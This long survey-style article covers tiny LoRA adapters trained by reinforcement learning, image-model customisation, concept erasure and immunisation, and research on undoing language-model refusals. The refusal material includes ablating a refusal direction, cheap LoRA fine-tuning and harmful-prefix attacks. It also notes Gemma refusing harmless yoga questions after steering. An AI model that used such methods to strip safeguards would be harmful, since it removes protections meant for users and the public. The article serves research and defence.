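The low baseline matters less for the comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, because both started from the same 76%. But a baseline that far below other measurements suggests that the model was losing marks for something other than its mathematics, such as giving answers in a format the grader rejected. Reinforcement learning would fix that quickly, since it rewards whatever the grader accepts, and this could explain some of its lead over supervised fine-tuning.

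### Why so few numbers might be enough

Morris and colleagues' main explanation is that supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn more information than reinforcement learning does. A worked solution contains the method, but also a particular wording and layout. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish the parts that matter, so the model has to learn all of them, and a tiny adapter doesn't have room. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is one bit per answer, right or wrong. Everything else about the answers varies at random and tends to cancel out over many attempts.

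This explains why a small adapter might suffice for reinforcement learning, but not why 13 parameters would be enough. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers each, give up to 90,000 bits of reward, while 13 parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits.

There is also evidence that tiny adapters can learn from a much richer signal. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a "teacher" with reinforcement learning and an ordinary rank-64 LoRA. A copy of the original model with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token, which carries far more information than one reward per answer. The tiny adapter ended up with about 10% higher rewards than one trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. In both methods, the model trained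 on its own answers. In Morris and colleagues' supervised runs, it trained on answers from elsewhere, and they acknowledge that training on its own outputs might behave differently. Their comparison therefore changes both the source of the answers and the number of bits in the training signal, and the source may matter as much.

A second explanation is that the model could already solve the problems and only had to change its style. Kulkarni and colleagues' results for the plain Qwen2.5-7B support this fairly directly. Before training, it scored 43.5% on MATH-500 when it sampled its tokens and 64.0% when it always took the most probable one. Training 256 parameters raised the sampled score to 60.4%, still below the untrained model's 64.0%, and raised the other by only 3.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model more often choose the tokens it already ranked as most probable.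 The 81-million-parameter LoRA raised the sampled score to 72.0%, so a larger adapter did add something more.

Zeng and colleagues offer the best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out answers a model can already produce. They gave a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If training only made existing answers more likely, the untrained version should catch up as the number of attempts grows. The trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead at up to 128 attempts. But the researchers trained every weight of the model, so tiny adapters might still only select among answers it can already produce.

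Morris and colleagues also suggest that the adapter may simply teach the model to write longer answers, which often helps in maths, and their larger adapters did produce longer ones. But length can't fully explain the gains. Zeng and colleagues found that one small Mistral model's answers grew longer but became incoherent text in several languages. In Kulkarni and colleagues' most dramatic case, training two numbers raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score from 41.5% to 68.8%, partly because the adapter removed surplus text by stopping a repetition loop in which many answers had ended.

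Finally, Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training, a possibility that Morris and colleagues raise themselves, citing Wu and others. That exposure could have come from leaked test questions, but also from synthetic text, which Zeng and colleagues point out Alibaba used heavily in pre-training. They also note that Qwen2.5 models follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-7B's reasoning habits hardly changed during that training, whereas in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, checking and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half of all answers. However, mathematical pre-training isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which its developer had trained further on mathematical text, got slightly worse on GSM8K with up to four trained parameters when it sampled tokens at random.

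These explanations overlap, but the evidence best fits the view that the model already has the skill and the adapter makes it use that skill more reliably. If so, the adapter's size is weaker evidence of how hard the task is than of what the model had already learned.

### Other models and other tasks

Morris and colleagues found that Qwen generally needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Meta's Llama 3 models to reach the same performance. A Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters, but its score barely changed with fewer than five. Qwen3-8B reached about 82% with one parameter, some 5 points above its baseline, and 94.7% with 13.

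Kulkarni and colleagues found an even sharper split between model families. Training four or fewer numbers changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. A rank-32 LoRA trained on the same problems raised Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so those two models could learn from the problems, but not with the tiny adapter. They could do so even though the problems were so hard that at least nine in ten groups of four answers all got the same reward and provided no training signal. Kulkarni and colleagues think the useful direction lies outside the few that TinyLoRA draws at random. These models are about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, so a model's family can matter more than its size.

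One way around this limit is to keep changing the directions. *BoostLoRA* (2026) trains a 12-number adapter, merges it into the weights, collects the problems the model still gets wrong, and trains a new adapter on them using new directions. After 20 rounds, Qwen2.5-3B scored 89.1% on GSM8K. A single adapter with the same total of 240 numbers scored 85.4%, and full fine-tuning scored 87.0%. Each round changes a matrix along only two directions, but the sum of 20 such changes can have rank 40.

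All of Morris and colleagues' results are in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and they say that science or creative writing may be different. Zhu and colleagues have since extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries. With Qwen3.5-4B, their compressed adapters kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy across these tasks and mathematics. Those tasks still have checkable answers, though, and the teacher first needed a full-sized LoRA to find the solution. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot. Its adapters, which have between a handful and a few hundred parameters, adjust how high the robot holds an object while carrying it.

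### What a tiny adapter makes possible

A very small adapter allows a mathematical guarantee that a large one doesn't. In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues proved a bound that, like the one based on d90, gets tighter as the adapter shrinks. Leaving out some smaller terms, it has the form

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C · ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the size of the compressed adapter in bits and m is the number of training problems. The bound holds with a chosen probability, 95% in their experiments. Their maths set has 456,285 problems. With an adapter of 1,000 bytes, the square root comes to about 0.08, a deduction of 8 percentage points. For a rank-1 LoRA with 2.5 million numbers at 16 bits each, it comes to about 5.5, or 550 points, which guarantees nothing.

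To make C small, they rounded each trained number to one of five values, which takes about 2.3 bits per number. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's, depending on the task, and 6 to 11 points below the adapted model's measured accuracy. This result is much firmer than the earlier bounds based on intrinsic dimension because it covers text generators with billions of parameters on realistic tasks. The guarantee applies only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and it covers the compressed adapter, not the teacher.

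With so few parameters, training doesn't need gradients, which are used to work out which way to adjust each parameter. Kulkarni and colleagues showed this in October 2026 using Bayesian optimisation. Their method tries a set of values for the trained parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and chooses the next values using a statistical model fitted to all the results so far. This kind of search is manageable with four parameters but not with millions.

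Across 2,098 training runs on ten models, the search matched or beat GRPO in most comparisons with up to four trained parameters, using about 30% of the computation. The exceptions were mainly the Instruct models, which had almost no room to improve, so the search sometimes selected changes that scored better only by chance and made the models slightly worse. It also fell behind GRPO at 64 and 256 parameters. Its main practical advantage is that it needs only as much memory as running the model. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, GRPO needed too much memory for three of the four designs with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the search ran on all four.

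### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

For reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, an ordinary LoRA often performs as well as full fine-tuning, or nearly so. Morris and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1, though they tried nothing below 3 million trained parameters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from models that have already been through reinforcement learning and tests how large an adapter is needed to reproduce the effect. A rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, matched the finished model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs of models tested. It was trained on only 100 problems to imitate the finished model's token probabilities,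 and it had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the original model.

LoRA falls short when the model has to learn more than the adapter can store. Supervised fine-tuning reaches that limit sooner than reinforcement learning, which is why it did poorly in Morris and colleagues' runs with adapters of under a million parameters. New facts are harder to teach than new habits because each fact takes up space in the adapter. Reinforcement learning has limits too. With an adapter of 100,352 parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.0% on the six maths tests, compared with 59.5% after full training.

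*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) had already found that a low-rank change has less room for new material but preserves more of what the model knew. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) went further, and Morris and colleagues cite it for the view that LoRA changes a model only superficially. Two models with the same maths score can still differ in ways the test doesn't measure, including how much of their earlier training survives.

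## How do small files change what image models produce, and can a removed concept be kept out?

A file of about 30 kilobytes can teach an image model a new word for one particular toy or one painter's style. Developers have tried to remove subjects and styles from image models by filtering the training data or editing the finished weights. Many of these removals work when a user simply types the removed name, but no method tested so far reliably keeps a subject out once other people can train the weights.

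### Where an image model can be adjusted

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-to-image diffusion model as having three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network removes noise step by step, guided by those numbers. An autoencoder converts between full-size pictures and the compressed form the denoising network works on. Most developers train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse already trained versions of the other two.

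The text encoder starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image model used in most of this research, each vector has 768 numbers. Adding a row to the table adds a word without changing any other weight.

The prompt then influences the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Every patch of the picture produces a query vector Q, and every token produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

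softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each patch therefore compares its query with all the keys and takes an average of the values, in which the best-matching tokens count most. For "a red kite over a beach", a patch of sky may draw mostly on "red" and "kite". *TRACE* (2025) notes that the matrices that produce the keys and values determine how the words affect the image, which makes them an obvious target for anyone who wants a cheap edit. The expensive alternative is to retrain the whole denoising network, which can change how the model draws as well as how it responds to prompts.

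### From one word to a whole model

Textual Inversion trains a single word vector. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) invented a placeholder word, S*, for an object or style shown in three to five pictures. They started its vector at the value for a rough description such as "cat", then trained only that vector, using the ordinary noise-prediction error on prompts like "a photo of S*". The new word works in ordinary sentences, so a user can ask for an oil painting of S*, or for a learned object in a learned style. The generated images kept details, such as the colour pattern on a teapot, that human descriptions of up to 30 words missed, but they were variations on the object rather than exact copies.

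A vector of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes per number. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) gives the typical size of a Textual Inversion file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as about 30 kilobytes, enough for about ten such vectors.

LoRA, the adapter made of two thin matrices, is the next size up. An ordinary LoRA can learn a face from a handful of pictures or a painting style from a few dozen. A Concept Slider is a LoRA that makes one attribute, such as a person's apparent age, stronger or weaker. It is trained on contrasting pairs of either pictures or prompts, and the prompt version needs no pictures.

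DreamBooth, in its original form, trains all the weights of the denoising network. It ties a new subject to a phrase such as "[V] dog", where [V] is a rare or invented word. With so few pictures there is a danger that every dog will turn into this dog, so training minimises two errors at once:

error on the subject's pictures, captioned "[V] dog" + λ · error on the model's own earlier pictures, captioned "dog"

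where λ sets how much the second part counts. The second part holds the general meaning of "dog" in place.

| Method | What training changes | Example pictures | File size | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | 3 to 5 | About 30 KB | An object or a style |
| Concept Sliders | A LoRA | None, in the text version | That of a LoRA | More or less of an attribute |
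| LoRA, rank 1, on some cross-attention matrices | About 100,000 numbers | Several | About 200 KB at two bytes per number | A face |
| DreamBooth | The whole denoising network | 3 to 10 | More than 5 GB | A particular person, pet or object |

All four methods date from 2021 to 2023, and people often run DreamBooth's training on a LoRA instead of the full weights. LoRA only needs weight matrices to attach to, so it carried over easily to newer image and video models built on different networks. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) still treated DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, which trains a small selection of the weights, as the standard ways to adapt an image model. It added two newer adapters, BOFT and LoHa, as a check. The main tests of safeguards in 2026 still ran on Stable Diffusion versions from 2022, so the numbers below may not carry over to current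 image and video generators.

### Does an adapter add anything new?

An adapter could be small because it only has to select something that the model can already draw. The best evidence comes from Dravid and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*. They trained about 65,000 rank-1 LoRAs on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each for a different person, and treated each adapter as a list of about 100,000 numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists vary most.

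To edit faces, the researchers reduced each adapter's 100,000 numbers to positions along 1,000 shared directions. Moving an adapter along one direction gave the person a beard, and another narrowed the eyes, while the person stayed recognisable. A random point in the shared space produced a working adapter for a person not in the collection, whose face was realistic and stayed the same from picture to picture. This suggests that the adapters store related information, because random mixtures of unrelated adapters would probably have produced nonsense.

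The shared directions also helped when there was only one photograph to train on. An ordinary LoRA trained on a single picture got a facial similarity score of 0.43. Restricting training to the shared directions raised this to 0.64, close to the 0.69 that an ordinary LoRA reached with several pictures. As in the language experiments with directions taken from earlier training runs, training fewer numbers worked better when the directions were well chosen.

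This doesn't show that every adapter only selects something the model can already draw. The training faces came from an image generator, so few of them can have differed much from what image models already draw. Faces with rare features came out as the nearest face that the shared directions could express, and cartoon characters came out as realistic people. Finding the directions also took 65,000 training runs.

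A single word vector learned by Textual Inversion can probably do little more than call up what the model can already produce, because the rest of the network stays fixed. Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They compared subjects that were common in Stable Diffusion's training data with subjects that were probably missing from it. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one of the ten digits out of one model's training data. Textual Inversion worked much worse for the subjects that were probably missing and for the omitted digit.

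LoRAs can even add an artist's style to a model trained only on photographs. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar images. They also replaced the usual text encoder, which had learned from pictures, with one trained only on text. Then they trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings. When people compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% thought the photograph-only model with its LoRA matched the style better. Stable Diffusion had trained on 600 million images, and Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the images in one of its main sources contained artwork.

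Their filter missed some art. A manual check of 10,000 remaining images found 71 that contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. Finding none in 10,000 is still compatible with up to about 2,700 paintings in the whole collection, but so few seem unlikely to explain good imitations of 17 different artists.

The LoRA added something, but it relied heavily on what the model had already learned. Ren and colleagues traced which training images had contributed most to a picture. For a Picasso imitation, the top five were all paintings from the LoRA's training examples. For imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were ordinary photographs, so a model may already have learned the colours, outlines and shapes of a style that is new to it.

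### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Ren and colleagues point out that their result is a problem for artists. Even if a developer leaves an artist's work out of the training data, a user with a few dozen reproductions can still add the style to the model.

Filtering is also difficult because image models can combine things they have seen separately. Leaving out every picture of a purple giraffe achieves little if the model has seen giraffes and purple objects. The developer has to remove all giraffes or all purple objects, which makes the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues describe a research team that removed all pictures of people from the training data, after which no prompt produced an image of a person, harmful or harmless.

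Creţu and colleagues tested a narrower filter that child-safety organisations recommend. It removes pictures of children, so that a model can't combine them with adult content. They used a harmless stand-in for the forbidden result, a child wearing glasses, and measured difficulty by the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

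1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At r = 25%, eleven attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found only 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. Models trained on the filtered data still produced the stand-in with high probability within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed about as few prompts to produce it as the unfiltered model did. Fine-tuning could reintroduce the subject even when the filter had missed nothing. Creţu and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

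They also suggest that adapting an open-weight model to the forbidden subject should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, which is a sensible standard. Ren and colleagues' fairly cheap model took 11,432 chip-hours to train. Creţu and colleagues say a typical LoRA takes less than one hour on a small graphics card.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Retraining a model each time somebody objects to something in it would be far too expensive, so researchers developed concept erasure, which edits the finished model instead. (Artists can also add faint noise to their pictures before posting them, to disrupt later training. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that this can't remove a style that a model has already learned.)

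Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, need only the name of the concept. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. For the same noisy picture, the teacher predicts the noise twice, once with the words "Van Gogh" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the words. The edited model then learns, when it gets the words, to make this prediction:

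target = ε(no prompt) − η · [ε("Van Gogh") − ε(no prompt)]

where ε stands for the teacher's prediction and η sets the strength. Suppose that for one entry the teacher predicts 0.50 without a prompt and 0.56 with it. At η = 1 the target is 0.44, so the words now push the picture away from Van Gogh as strongly as they used to push towards him. In terms of probability, the edited model divides the likelihood of each picture by how strongly that picture suggests the concept, raised to the power η.

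Later methods are even faster. Unified Concept Editing calculates new cross-attention weights without training, so that the erased words produce different keys and values but the words on a separate list keep their original ones. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one chip.

Erasure does well on the simplest test, which is to ask for the concept by name. Gandikota and colleagues reported that it also removed more explicit content than filtering the training data had for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They made the stronger claim that users couldn't circumvent the change even with access to the weights, because the weights themselves had been changed.

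Pham and colleagues showed within months that this was wrong. They tested all seven erasure methods they could find for Stable Diffusion and recovered erased concepts from every one. They did this without changing any weights, by giving the model inputs other than the erased name. One test used ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes. A classifier recognised the requested object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures, in 0.2% after Gandikota and colleagues' erasure, and in 60.1% after recovery. For the five methods that edit weights, the average after recovery was between 40% and 60%, though one of them, Forget-Me-Not, kept chain saws, churches and springer spaniels at or near zero.

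They argue that erasure works more like a filter on the input than a deletion. The training objective specifies how the model should respond to certain words, but does little to directly constrain how it responds to other inputs. The ability to draw a church stays in the weights, but the word "church" no longer triggers it.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) supports this with a different test. If a model had really lost a concept, no plausible starting noise should lead it to a good picture of that concept, but such noise existed across many methods and categories. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that adding random noise during denoising gives an erased model some chance, possibly tiny, of producing the concept. The proof assumes that a trace of the concept remains, so it isn't evidence that one does.

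It isn't always clear how much erasing a concept should remove. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that erasing "vehicle" should also remove "car" and "red car", which tests of a single name don't check. It also argues that evaluators should look for damage to neighbouring concepts.

### Erased concepts come back by accident

Erasing a concept by editing a model changes its weights only slightly, so further small changes can unintentionally disturb the erasure. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes a model in which researchers had erased the concept of cars. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model drew a car in response to "a photo of an airplane".

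Li, Xiong and colleagues measured this effect for seven erasure methods. They erased guns from each model, then used DreamBooth to teach it a particular dog from four pictures. The table gives the percentage of attempts that still produced a gun, first in a basic test and then with prompts designed to get around the erasure.

| Erasure method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
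| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 2 | 24 | 20 | 51 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8 | 10 | 36 | 48 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 | 64 | 70 |
| SPM | 22 | 24 | 60 | 68 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 10 | 48 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 36 | 56 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Every score got worse, but some of the differences are very small. All the basic scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so a rise of two points may come from a single picture. The results were also less consistent on a second set of adversarial prompts, where the score for Gandikota and colleagues' method fell from 47% to 24% after the same dog training.

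Li, Xiong and colleagues developed their own erasure method, SHACE. Attention layers divide their work among parallel units called heads, and the researchers found that some heads change very little during ordinary fine-tuning. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched and erases the concept elsewhere in the network. They reason that later fine-tuning tends to bring the stable heads back towards their original behaviour, which would undo any erasure stored there.

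The paper's control experiments only partly support this explanation. After the dog training, the basic score rose from 0% to 34% with no protected heads, but protecting 30 random heads kept it at 4%, as did protecting the 30 least stable ones. Choosing stable heads helped with adversarial prompts, where the score after training was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Much of the benefit in the basic test therefore seems to come from restricting where the erasure goes, whichever heads the developer protects.

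The dog training represents an accident rather than a deliberate attack. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and similar methods offer no guarantee against someone who intentionally trains the erased concept back in.

### Immunising a model against later training

Immunisation tries to stop exactly that person. The developer changes the weights before release so that later training on a chosen concept goes badly. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, were the first to do this for text-to-image models against adapters, and they set it up as one optimisation problem inside another:

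choose θ to maximise L(θ, φ*), where φ* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ is the model's weights, φ is the adapter weights that a future user will train, and L is the error on pictures of the concept. The inner problem imitates the user by finding the adapter with the lowest error. In the outer problem, the developer looks for model weights that keep the error high even with that adapter. Solving the inner problem fully each time would be too slow, so IMMA alternates between one training step on φ and one on θ, carrying φ over between rounds. It changes only the model's cross-attention layers.

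Zheng and Yeh started with models from which they had erased one of ten objects. A classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of pictures. After brief LoRA training on that object, this rose to 45.5% for the ordinary erased models but only to 2.2% for the immunised ones. Immunisation also badly damaged the models' ability to draw the other nine objects, whose recognition rate fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

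For painting styles they compared the pictures with reference works and reported the gap as a percentage:

gap = (similarity without immunisation − similarity with it) / similarity without it

A gap of zero means that immunisation made no difference. Across eight artists, the average gap was about 6% on one automatic measure of similarity and 24% on the other two. All 30 people in a user study found that the unprotected model's pictures were closer to the originals. The protection was much weaker when DreamBooth was used to teach the model everyday objects, with average gaps of 2% and 12% on two measures. For a chair and a lighthouse, the immunised model's pictures were closer to the originals than the unprotected model's were.

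*GIFT* (2025) dealt with some of these problems. Across 26 immunised models, it preserved permitted concepts better than IMMA did, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which adaptation method a user will choose.

A broader test came in November 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, asked whether the protection survives when the later training differs from the training that the developer simulated. They tested IMMA and a newer method, CLAMP, whose designers meant it to last through thousands of training steps. These are the gaps averaged over five artists, including Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade:

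| Later training | IMMA | CLAMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the developer assumed | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Different training examples | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Different training settings | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Same outputs, but rewritten starting weights | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Reparameterisation, in the last row, changes the weights without changing what the model draws. The protection still shrank, so it must depend partly on how the released file stores the model's behaviour. With MIMA, a method that immunises against several artists at once, the average gap fell from 20.8% to −5.3% under different training settings. The negative gap means the immunised model learned the styles better than the unprotected one.

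The size of the loss varied. With different training examples, CLAMP's gap for the painter Kelly McKernan fell only from 37.2% to 31.9%, while IMMA's fell from 23.6% to −1.5%. But a developer can't know beforehand which artists will see only a small loss.

Having the developer simulate more kinds of training didn't restore IMMA's protection in tests by Li, Wang and colleagues. They immunised with five different captions instead of one, but when the later training used yet another caption, IMMA's average gap was 8.8%, about the same as the original version's 9.1%. Simulating the altered training settings didn't restore the protection either. IMMA seems to make a few particular training runs fail while leaving the style about as easy to learn in other ways.

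## Why does so small a change undo a language model's refusals?

A language model's refusals are easy to undo mainly because refusal training changes so little. It teaches the model to open its answers to certain requests with an apology, but barely changes what the model knows about those subjects. (Concept erasure in image models has the same weakness, since it blocks a word but the model can still produce the picture.) Someone undoing refusal training therefore only has to remove a habit, not teach the model anything new. The evidence for this explanation is good for ordinary chat models and weaker for recent models that reason at length before they answer. The most direct test would be to count how many numbers further training has to set before the refusals disappear, but nobody seems to have done this.

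### What the model still knows

If refusals are a thin layer, a model should know as much without them as with them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested this on ten open-weight models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They scored each model before and after removing its refusals:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

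Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as biology, that the model answers correctly. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology, and the modified ones with up to 95%. The modification hardly changed their accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying those accuracies by 95% compliance gives scores of 0.52 and 0.81. With their refusals intact, nearly all the models scored below 0.05 at every size, so the safety gap between the original and modified models widened with scale. A developer who tests only the model with its refusals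 intact will not see this difference between small and large models.

The formula probably understates how much scale matters. With four options per question, a model that guesses every answer would still score about 0.25. A standard correction for guessing lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, so the largest can answer about twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest.

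The claim that nothing else changes also needs qualifying. An automatic judge rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though larger models lost less. Fine-tuning had done damage that did not show up in the multiple-choice test. A second method, tampering with the model's activations, left answer quality about the same. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, both with ordinary safeguards.

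Such tampering was already cheap in 2023. That year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a LoRA adapter trained for under $200 left the model refusing less than 1% of harmful requests.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training acts mostly on the opening of an answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

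They then gave the base versions of both models, which had received no refusal training, the first words of a refusal to continue. Without those words, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A model learns from ordinary text in pre-training how to continue a refusal that has already begun. Refusal training could therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more probable.

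To check whether real training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p(token) · log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

Here p is the chat model's probability for each possible next token and q is the base model's. D is zero where the two agree. D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once an answer is past its opening, the chat model behaves much like one without refusal training. When the answer already contained the start of a harmful reply, the chat models' chance of producing harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

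Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to the training. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word and hardly ever start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer for the reward to penalise it there.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples exploits the same weakness. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples, the errors were largest at the first few tokens, so training made the largest adjustments there. The share of test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The large early-token adjustments explain why so few steps are enough, but they are little evidence of how few parameters need to change.

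These measurements come from two old 7-billion-parameter models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it relies on the 2024 paper for this. It introduces a model that assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. In this model, the difference from the untrained model is spread over the whole assessment, with a peak near the decision, so shallowness seems to result from the usual training method and to be avoidable.

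### One direction in the activations

A model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer for every token, and these numbers are its activations. In Llama-3 8B the list has 4,096 entries. A direction is another list r of the same length, and the sum

r · x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

measures how strongly the activations x point that way. Many researchers think that models represent features such as the topic or the mood of a text as directions of this kind.

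In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the model's activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. A rank-one change to the weights had the same effect as removing the direction and did little harm to the models' other abilities.

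The strength of the result varied with the model and the prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the modified Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time, but only 22.6% of the time when the developer's written safety instructions preceded the request. Those instructions made almost no difference for Qwen 7B.

Zhao and others (2025), summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that a model's activations have separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. A model can stop refusing while its activations still mark the request as harmful. This fits the thin-layer explanation well, because the model can still detect harm after it has lost its response to it.

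### Does one direction still suffice?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In July, Winninger reported in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* that one direction was enough to undo refusals in small models but not in larger ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Three removed | Five removed |
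| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Qwen3-8B, yet it lost most of its refusals with one direction, and so did a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in Arditi and colleagues' tests. Unlike those two models, the Qwen3 models write out long reasoning before they answer. That may give them more than one chance to refuse, though Winninger didn't test this separately.

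The extra directions are also hard to interpret. Adding the first one to Qwen3-8B's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, as expected. Adding the second produced some refusals and then nonsense, and the third and fourth had little effect. In the 14-billion-parameter model, removing all five directions left most refusals intact. This could mean that refusals depend on many directions, or just that the method didn't find the right ones. Winninger considers measurement the critical weakness of the study, since rewording the automatic judge's instructions can change the scores.

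In October, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter definition of a behaviour's dimension. A behaviour has dimension t if t directions are enough both to produce it and to suppress it, fewer directions do worse, and more add almost nothing. By this standard, refusals of harmful requests had dimension one in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. This result did not extend to refusals in general. When the researchers told a model to turn down every request, including a question about nuclear fission, even five directions did not reliably control its refusals.

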